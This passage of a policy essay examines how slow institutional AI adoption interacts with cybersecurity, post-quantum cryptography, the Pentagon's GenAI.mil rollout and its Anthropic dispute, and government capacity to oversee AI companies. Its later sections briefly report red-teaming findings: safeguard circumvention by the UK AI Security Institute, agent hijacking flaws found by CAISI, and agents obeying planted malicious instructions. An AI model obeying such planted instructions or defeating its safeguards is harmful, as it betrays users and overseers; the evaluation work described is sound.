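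The negative numbers in the last row mean that attackers, on average, exploited flaws before a patch existed, whereas in 2018 they took 63 days after the patch. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited. Faster patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch, so against these attacks institutions have to rely on isolating important systems, monitoring their logs and being able to recover.

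### What the ECB told banks

The ECB's letter of 7 July 2026 to bank chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), covers both kinds of attack. Buch asks banks to prepare for more, and more frequent, patches, starting with machines that face the internet. In the worked example, attackers are most likely to break into those machines before they are patched. She also asks banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, and therefore to divide up their networks and rehearse recovery. She recommends second login checks and complete lists of equipment, which would have helped the personnel office and Change Healthcare.

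In its letter, the ECB tells banks to replace or update unsupported systems, or to surround them with extra protection where replacement is not feasible. It also tells them to assess flaw-finding AI tools thoroughly before deploying them. A bank can therefore follow this advice and still adopt AI cautiously, provided it is quick to maintain its existing systems.

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest yearly review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. In a June speech, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) said that banks had dealt with almost three quarters of the findings from the 2024 cyber stress test, leaving more than a quarter open two years later. Even so, no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank. He argued that banks' investment in defence had led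 many attackers to choose less prepared sectors instead. If he is right, hospitals bear some of the risk that banks avoid.

Smaller banks and hospitals also depend on contractors to patch their systems. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* describes many outside software suppliers with uneven patching records. An institution that avoids the big cloud companies may rely on a small local firm that patches monthly.

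### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is an old system that nearly every institution uses. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move to newer methods faster, because AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

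Mathematicians designed the newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. The newer methods rest on different mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for them in 2024, and the AI companies' findings do not affect those standards. Both companies will move their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027. They had earlier planned to take several years.

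The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. That was sensible protection for everyone else, but it means institutions cannot learn anything useful by waiting. A hospital's security chief knows that something is weak but not whether the hospital uses it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that even the centre heard through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery is new and valid but poses "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

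### What delay exposes

Some of the damage from waiting happens long before anyone can break the encryption. NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb shows who should worry. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the institution will take to switch, and z is how long it will be before an adversary can break the old method.

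Suppose z is 10 years and switching takes 4. A payment instruction that stays sensitive for a year is safe, since 1 + 4 is less than 10. The identity of an intelligence source may need protection for 30 years, and an adversary who recorded a message about it just before the switch could read it for the last 24 of those years. A child's medical record may stay sensitive even longer. Each year of delay adds another year of messages to the adversary's collection, and switching later does not protect the messages already collected.

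Nobody outside a few companies and governments knows how much the new discoveries have shortened z, the time until the encryption can be broken. If z fell to three years, attackers could immediately read payments the bank sent in the fourth year. Banks also use cryptography to prove that an instruction is genuine, and an attacker who broke it could forge instructions without having collected any old data.

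### How far each sector has moved

Progress is hard to compare, because governments have published more deadlines than results.

- **Defence.** The NSA issued its list of approved methods for national security systems in 2022, and Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to it in March. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted a deadline of 1 January 2027 under that standard, which the NSA has long set as the date for new purchases to comply. Yet the first step in the NSA's December advice is to list where each system uses cryptography. Many operators have presumably not finished doing so.
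- **Civilian government.** A presidential order of 22 June 2026 sped up the federal move, and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies instructions two days later.
- **Finance.** The ECB told banks in July that the change "must start now", but set no date and promised a separate letter.
- **Health.** Public figures on hospitals' progress are scarce. The June order commits the US government to helping the owners of critical infrastructure, a category that includes hospitals, according to The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*.

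British organisations have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption, and Whitehouse said that these deadlines "aren't optional". He said that this encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. A few large companies carry most of that traffic, however, so the figure is probably a poor guide to whether a hospital's laboratory system or a bank's private links are protected.

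Late adopters of the cloud may be the last to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Whitehouse expects people who use reputable online services and automatically updated devices to get the new protection without doing anything. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, backed the US call to speed up the transition, so many of their customers can expect the companies to do much of the work. An institution that runs its own systems has to find and replace every use of the old methods itself. An isolated network has more time, since an adversary who cannot record its traffic has nothing to decrypt.

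### Is there still a case for waiting?

New cryptography can fail too. In 2022 two researchers at a Belgian university broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one processor core. An institution that had relied on SIKE alone would have done better to wait. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of the new standards. Whitehouse said the attack was "not in the same ballpark" as the discovery about methods in use.

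Institutions can guard against such failures without delay by encrypting data with both an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE this way in 2019, and when SIKE was later broken, the old method still protected the data. Combining methods uses some extra computing power and makes systems more complicated, and the NSA does not require it.

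Delay makes more sense for equipment. Many devices use a method built into the hardware to check that updates are genuine, and the NSA warns that owners may be unable to change it later. A hospital that buys infusion pumps with the old method this winter may have to replace them early or accept the risk that someone could one day forge an update. If it can safely keep its current pumps for another year, it would do better to wait for a model with the new method and specify that method in the tender.

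## The Pentagon's move from restricting generative AI to mass use

Many late adopters have no plan for how their delay will end, unlike a hospital that keeps its old pumps for a year until a safer model reaches the market. One objection to delay is that it tends to end in a rush, and Vaintrob's essay is among the works that make this argument.

1. While an institution delays, the pressure to adopt grows, because comparable organisations move ahead and its own staff want the tools.
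2. A crisis or a new leadership eventually releases that pressure.
3. The institution then adopts so fast that it skips checks it would have made if it had started earlier and moved gradually.
4. Therefore delay makes the eventual adoption less safe.

If this is right, the claim that delay acts as a brake accounts for only the first half of its effects. The third premise is the hardest to test, because it compares what an institution did with what it would otherwise have done. The Pentagon is the obvious test case, since it went from restricting generative AI to urging about three million people to use it in little more than two years.

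### From pilots to GenAI.mil

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. The next month the Space Force stopped its staff from using web-based generative AI tools on government computers because it was worried about data security. In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the unclassified network. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, has since described such systems as "homebrew, bespoke models". He said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

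In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Officials have given these figures for its use:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.2 million | Separate users |
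| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Disputed |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who has used it, including about 500,000 near-daily users |
| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

*The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (The Next Web) describes the June figure as daily users, while *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes it as the number of personnel using AI. Rogelberg's reading is much more likely, since Mazol put near-daily users at about half a million three months later. The last two rows also conflict, because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives more people for a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole history two days earlier. Officials are probably counting in different ways.

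The starting date is also uncertain. Mazol dates the figure of 80,000 to January 2025, but Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, dated it to December 2025. If Mazol is right, the growth to 1.5 million took about 17 months rather than six. By either account, around half of the workforce had tried generative AI by the autumn of 2026.

### Pressure and its release

The first premise fits the Pentagon fairly well. Michael said the department was trying to catch up with "what's basic in the commercial world", and that staff came to GenAI.mil already familiar with chatbots from home. But fast growth does not by itself show pent-up demand, because the department also pushed staff hard to use the tool. Posters in the Pentagon highly encouraged employees to use it. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, according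 to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Another official has told staff not to bring in any work they have not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Some of the pressure came from staff losses rather than delay. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme and that the remaining staff had to do more with less. An early adopter that lost as many people would also have looked to AI to fill the gap.

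New leadership released the pressure, as the second premise predicts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Michael both championed the platform. The pressure was not released by a crisis, at least at first. Glassman mentioned the war with Iran as a reason staff needed the help, but GenAI.mil was already running when that war began.

The Pentagon's long wait for a shared cloud ended differently, in the slow, multi-supplier contract that replaced JEDI.

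### What staff do with it

Most of the use is shallow. Michael described people drafting job descriptions, summarising meetings and building budgets.

Agents may be a deeper form of use. Staff used a tool in Gemini to build more than 100,000 of them in under five weeks in spring 2026. The agents can draft reports on completed operations, analyse operational data and review images. It is unclear from the count how many are still used, or how many are only saved instructions. Access also seems uneven, since one official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents."

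The same official pays for a personal subscription to Anthropic's Claude and said that 20 minutes with it at home achieves as much as four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether the work done at home included government work. Still, a gap that large is a strong temptation to use unapproved tools, even in a department that has approved three chatbots.

Reports to Congress deserve more attention than job descriptions, because legislators use them to check on the department. The number that Congress requires rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Michael said AI could cut the work on a report from 200 hours to five. Glassman described a short-staffed team that wrote a report with GenAI.mil and called it their best in five years. He did not identify the report, and the praise was the team's own.

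Five hours leaves little time for checking. If a report makes 100 factual statements and a person needs three minutes to trace each one to its source, the checking alone would take the whole five hours. The Next Web considers this kind of drafting fairly low-risk because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic, but that depends on somebody doing the review. People who spend 200 hours assembling a report also learn the subject, which helps them notice a wrong number, while someone who loads the documents into a chatbot may not learn it. The department could add 20 hours of checking to every report and still save 175 hours on each.

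### Who evaluates GenAI.mil?

The Pentagon kept at least one kind of check, approving ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil about eight weeks after the early July date OpenAI had expected (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), though testing may not have caused the delay.

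Security testing checks whether a product could leak data or let an attacker in, but it does not measure how often the answers are wrong. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessments of the quality of GenAI.mil's output. Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains in efficiency, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a chatbot, unlike Word, supplies much of the content.

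It is unclear which office, if any, judges that content. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office runs a GenAI.mil Task Force, but the task force's job is to speed up adoption, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The department may run evaluations that it does not publish, and individual units may check their own work.

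The number of agents is not a good excuse for having no such evaluation. Spending an hour on each of the 100,000 agents would occupy about 55 people for a year, but one person could examine a random sample of 400 in ten weeks. That sample would estimate the share of agents with a common fault, such as citing rules that do not exist, to within about five percentage points. It could easily miss rare faults. If one agent in 1,000 were dangerous, the sample would have a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. The evaluators would therefore also need to examine every agent that handles operational data, which requires a list of what each agent does.

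### The cuts to the weapons testing office

The Pentagon does have an office for independent evaluation, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, but it oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. By law it must approve the plans for such tests on major programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

In May 2025, about six months before GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year. The office was back up to 45 posts by September.

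Its list of programmes shrank as well, from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and in some cases the office decided that it no longer needed to be involved. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. (This is a rough measure, since the posts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel.)

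GAO examined the effects between January and June 2026. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the officers who assess individual programmes said they had more to cover, including some in fields they did not know. Defense News mentions electronic warfare as a particular gap. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and a shortage of secure rooms made classified programmes harder to oversee. The officers thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO found a higher risk of this, but no confirmed case.

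Congress had told the office to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, on how the reorganisation had affected its testing. The office had not reported by May. If AI can draft such a report in five hours, writing time probably did not cause the delay.

Hegseth defended his wider changes to weapons buying by saying "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that troops are also in danger when they fight with old equipment because its replacement is stuck in development. GAO agrees that development is too slow, and found that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first working capability. But it describes testing as usually the "canary in the coal mine", which reveals unrealistic plans made years before. Its remedy is to involve testers earlier, which is harder with fewer of them.

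These cuts are weak evidence about the third premise of the rush argument. The office tests weapons, not workplace chatbots, and there is no sign that it would have evaluated GenAI.mil with its full staff. The cuts were also a political choice by leaders who wanted to move faster in general, not a result of delay in adopting AI. The same leaders promoted GenAI.mil, so fast adoption and weaker checking would have appeared together at the Pentagon even if neither affected the other.

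The comparison will become more relevant as weapons use more AI. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in its 2027 budget, compared with $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy the year before, according to The Next Web. The reorganisation abolished the testing office's directorate for emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

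### The dispute with Anthropic

On its classified networks, unlike on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon had already built one company's model, Anthropic's Claude, into important work. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence and plan strikes.

Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, led to a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. The company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". A senior official told Axios that both categories had large grey areas, and that the department could not negotiate every use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

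On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He gave it six months to hand its work to another provider and barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

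Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the measures to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 under the other law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected it to agree.

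The courts are deciding how far the government may go in penalising a supplier, but the effort to remove Claude is more useful for judging how much the Pentagon depended on the model.

- **5 March.** Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, wrote that the military had reportedly used Claude in the war after Trump's order.
- **17 March.** Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
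- **10 September.** Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven some months before. Hegseth's six months had already run out.
- **11 October.** Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

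Replacing Claude took so long partly because staff had to remove it from each system separately and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network, according to Scientific American.

The Pentagon could leave its main AI supplier in about seven months, during a war, which is quick by the standards of its cloud contracts. But it chose when to leave, and a sudden failure would have been more serious. If Claude had gone offline without warning in March, the units that relied on it would have had no other model in place for weeks at least.

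Michael has called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The department then repeated the mistake on GenAI.mil, which offered only Gemini for almost nine months. Both systems now have several suppliers. Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and openly available models such as Nvidia's Nemotron as replacements for Claude. These alternatives probably explain why the Pentagon could drop a product it already used, while the agencies using Microsoft's GCC High felt unable to.

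No one has published a comparison of how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he was a party to the dispute. Sankar also has an interest in saying the switch was painless, because he says the ability to switch models is driving Palantir's commercial growth. Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own characteristic ways, so analysts who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes had to start again with other models, a setback that would be hard to see in either account.

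The switch also changed who can oversee military use of AI. Anthropic had tried to set limits by contract, but the Pentagon's newer agreements with other companies allow all lawful uses, which leaves the limits to the law and the department. Supporters can reasonably argue that a democracy should limit its armed forces through law rather than a supplier's terms, but someone still has to notice when a use breaks the law. More than 580 Google employees argued in an April letter to their chief executive that the company cannot monitor its AI on networks cut off from the internet. The Pentagon therefore has almost all of the visibility into how the military uses AI, and Mazol said the department plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

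### Speed and the capacity to check

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. That leaves about 14 seconds per strike. He also said that AI does not pick the targets, and other people may review the plan before anyone acts on it. But in the old process 50 people each had two weeks to notice that something was wrong. Much of this checking happened without anyone organising it, because the work was slow, and the same is true of a report to Congress that takes 200 hours to write.

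An institution that speeds up its work with AI loses some checks without deciding to, and has to replace them deliberately. At the Pentagon, AI adoption grew very fast while the best-known evaluation office shrank. Leaders made these two decisions separately, and could have adopted AI just as late and just as fast while using some of the saved hours for review.

The case supports the first two premises of the rush argument better than the third. The Pentagon waited, pressure to adopt generative AI grew, and new leaders then rushed to adopt it. But security testing continued, and nobody has shown that the department would have measured the quality of AI's answers if it had started in 2023. The earlier pilots offer little evidence on this point, because the department has not published error rates for them comparable with GenAI.mil's. Waiting may even have helped, since by December 2025 the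 everyday faults of chatbots were common knowledge and the available products were much better than those the department had built itself.

The Pentagon could answer part of the question at little expense by comparing 50 reports to Congress that staff drafted with AI with 50 that they wrote without it. Reviewers who didn't know which were which would trace the facts in each report to their sources. If the AI-drafted reports contained more errors, the department could use the difference to decide how many hours of checking to restore.

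## Slow governments and the power to govern AI companies

The Pentagon can decide for itself how much checking to restore to its reports. Governments also have to decide what AI companies may build and sell, and slow adoption could weaken their ability to do that too. Vaintrob makes the fullest case for this worry in an essay about the US federal government.

### Why a slow government might lose control

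AI may cause problems faster than officials can understand them. Vaintrob compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when finance grew more complex but regulators' monitoring did not keep up. Tools that check compliance automatically might help, but agencies would need years to buy them, train staff and update old systems, so they would have to start before the problems appear.

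Slow government adoption of AI may also weaken democracy. Groups that use AI well may grow rich and lobby more effectively, while the officials who answer to voters fall behind. Power may shift inside the government too, because a department that can handle more work may take on more responsibility without anyone planning it. By August 2023 US agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts, only $118 million of it from agencies outside the Defense Department.

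Vaintrob adds that a fixed delay becomes a bigger handicap if AI improves at an increasing rate. Suppose the usefulness of AI doubles every year and the government is always two years behind the companies. When the companies are at 4, the government is at 1, a gap of 3. A year later they are at 8 and 2, a gap of 6. But the companies' AI is still four times as useful as the government's, so whether the government has lost ground depends on the job. The growing gap will matter to inspectors who must keep up with the volume of what companies do. An agency defending its network against attackers may care more about the ratio, which worsens only if the delay lengthens or the doubling speeds up.

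Fast adoption has dangers of its own, and Vaintrob describes several:

- People who control a government's AI systems could use them to read sensitive data or steer decisions, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect or reverse.
- Agencies could trade reliability for efficiency where this is unsafe. Automated military systems, for instance, might escalate a conflict.
- Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and government demand could attract more investment into AI development.

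Vaintrob therefore favours measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, repairing government data and making low-risk purchases easier. Safeguards should be few and strong, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis. Vaintrob also suggests fallbacks in case these measures fail. If the government never catches up, outside auditors, state governments or other countries could do some of its work. If it adopts AI in a rush, emergency teams of experts could join agencies temporarily.

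The essay presents good evidence that the US government uses less AI than private firms, but almost no evidence that agencies using more AI are better at governing AI companies. Critics focused on the second claim.

### Ability or willingness?

Some readers who share the essay's fears about advanced AI think governments are able to regulate it but lack the will. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest AI developers write and follow safety plans. These readers consider the bill competently drafted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and wider use of chatbots in state offices would hardly have changed his decision.

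Defenders of the essay reply that governments need both. Opponents of regulation often argue that officials would botch it, so greater competence might also win support. A law that requires safety tests achieves little if nobody in government can tell when a company has skipped them. SB 1047 is decent evidence that legislators can write a sensible bill without much AI in their offices, but it never took effect, so it provides no evidence about enforcement.

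A more troubling objection is that officials who rely on AI will hesitate to restrict it, because doing so would disrupt their own work. Vaintrob notes that Microsoft, which has about 85% of the US government's market for office software, seems unusually hard to hold accountable. FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High fits this pattern. The reply is that a government with no experts of its own, or with only one supplier, would be in an even weaker position. Having several suppliers helped the Pentagon to drop Claude, but it would help much less if the government wanted to restrict them all at once, for example by requiring every new model to be tested before release.

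The essay claims that governments will lose bargaining power as customers if a few companies come to dominate AI. Critics also doubt this, since governments make the laws, but a monopolist can charge a high price even to a customer that writes the laws. Hiring more technical staff could backfire if engineers are keener on fast AI development than the public is. Without such staff, however, officials would have to take technical advice from outsiders, many of whom work for the AI companies.

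### Slow uptake as a natural check

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than software does. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Their main reason, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary they reviewed in draft, is that testers struggle to foresee every condition in which a complicated model will have to work. Their example is Epic's sepsis model.

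On this view, a hospital that waits is avoiding a tool that nobody has tested well enough. Companies have reason to hold back too, because AI they cannot control loses them money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of letting AI do whole jobs unsupervised to act as a "natural check against ceding too much control", and they want regulation to strengthen it. They also warn that headline figures exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

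Second Thoughts raises two doubts. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas organisations had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. Careless organisations may also outcompete careful ones, which would then feel pressure to follow. The Pentagon's rush to GenAI.mil supports part of the second doubt.

The two authors have since described limits to this natural check. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. A hospital's caution delays its own use of AI but not a criminal's. They think restricting the release of models gives defenders a few extra months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would rather have governments invest in defences, including AI-assisted security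 tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. Some of the most cautious institutions would then have to accept AI tools sooner. They concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions.

They do not defend delay for its own sake either. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology at enormous cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but that those who aim to preserve the status quo end up blocking progress. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

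Their disagreement with Vaintrob depends largely on where the danger arises. According to the newsletter, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene. If so, cautious hospitals, banks and ministries are part of how society controls AI. But if a model can do harm inside the company that built it, or as soon as attackers have a similar one, the institutions' caution does little to protect anyone. Narayanan (2026) allows for this possibility in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says he thinks the framework is right unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

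### Does delay slow AI development?

Another objection to faster adoption is that government contracts give AI companies more money to build stronger models. If so, slow adoption by governments also slows AI development, which some people would count as a benefit.

The known sums are small. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, and a month later it announced contracts with the same maximum for Anthropic, Google and xAI. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, The Wall Street Journal reported. The contract's maximum is 0.4% of that, or about a day and a half of sales. For a company whose revenue doubles every year, losing a share s of its revenue sets it back by

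log₂(1 / (1 − s)) years

When s is 0.4%, the setback is about two days.

Known contracts understate government demand, because agencies also buy AI through cloud companies and contractors such as Palantir, and intelligence agencies publish little about their purchases. But even if cautious institutions of every kind withheld 10% of a company's revenue, the formula gives a setback of about eight weeks. The actual setback would probably be shorter, because investors fund much of AI development and can make up for missing sales.

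Most banks and hospitals already use generative AI, so they are not withholding much money from AI companies. They hold back mainly from deep uses, and this may affect the companies' learning more than their revenue.

In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so adoption limits the speed of innovation. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for their systems to fail in real conditions, while people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Self-driving cars took about two decades to develop, partly for this reason. By contrast, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed three hours to become better than any human.

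Cautious hospitals therefore probably slow the development of medical AI. They do much less to slow AI that writes software or proves theorems, because a computer can check many of its answers and developers can train it without anyone's permission. Recursive self-improvement would rely heavily on this kind of AI, so the caution of hospitals and ministries is a poor defence against it.

Military demand may have effects that sales figures don't measure. It could contribute to an arms race, and the Pentagon influences the limits that companies set on their products, since the suppliers that replaced Anthropic agreed to allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon's spending could also grow. The $54.6 billion it requested for autonomous warfare in 2027 exceeds OpenAI's annual revenue. Most of that will presumably buy drones and other equipment, but a tenth of it spent on AI models would equal 11% of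 OpenAI's revenue.

A government can also cost a company more than the value of a contract. When Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he threatened its sales to every military contractor. Yet *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that less than nine months later Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Losing its largest known government customer had not stopped its growth.

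### Small expert bodies

Governing AI companies takes expertise, but a government might get it without using AI widely. A small group that tests models full time may learn more about how they fail than a large department, such as the Pentagon, that uses them to write memos.

Britain has tried this approach. In 2023 its government set up a taskforce of AI specialists, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in a civil service of about half a million people.

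By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release. It had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, although this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

The institute also tested Mythos. In April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, it reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three out of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and nobody was defending the simulated network. A month later, the ECB still had no access to the model, despite its legal powers over banks. The institute's working relationship with Anthropic probably helped it get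 access, though we can't tell how much.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has had much less money. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, enough for 40 specialists at $250,000 each with nothing left for computing.

CAISI has still found serious problems. In 2025 its staff discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking agents could, about half the time, have taken control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had completed more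 than 40 evaluations.

CAISI could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an agreement, because anyone can download them. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. CAISI is an American agency comparing American products with a foreign rival's, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

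Both bodies depend on the companies' consent to test models that nobody can download. No British or US federal law requires a developer to let them test a model before release, and neither body can stop a release. The UK institute's findings may persuade a company to improve its safeguards, but the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Small bodies also cannot protect a whole country. A hundred specialists can show that a model can break into a network, but they cannot patch the computers of thousands of hospitals. That work needs competent people in many agencies, so Vaintrob's case for raising ability across government is stronger here. But hospitals need staff who can install patches and read logs more than staff who use chatbots.

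### METR and the need for access

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows what an expert body can learn about an AI company without a legal right to information. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that the company had let it see. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the work, "with substantial uncertainty". If the models used to gain one unit a year and now gain two, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, and they would gain 1.2 without it.

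If AI keeps improving this fast, slow adoption will be a bigger problem for governments. If AI doubles in usefulness every six months instead of every year, a government two years behind the companies will face companies whose AI is 16 times as useful as its own, instead of four times.

But METR's estimate covers only one company and only tasks with clear goals. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI is improving much faster on tasks whose results are easy to verify than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

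Outsiders cannot settle this by reading METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, and publishing them might well have done so. METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence, so the redactions did not weaken their analysis, but everyone else has to trust their judgement.

Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, which are reasons to doubt it. But METR was willing to contradict the company, concluding that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. A government relying only on Anthropic's report would have underestimated how fast the company's models were improving.

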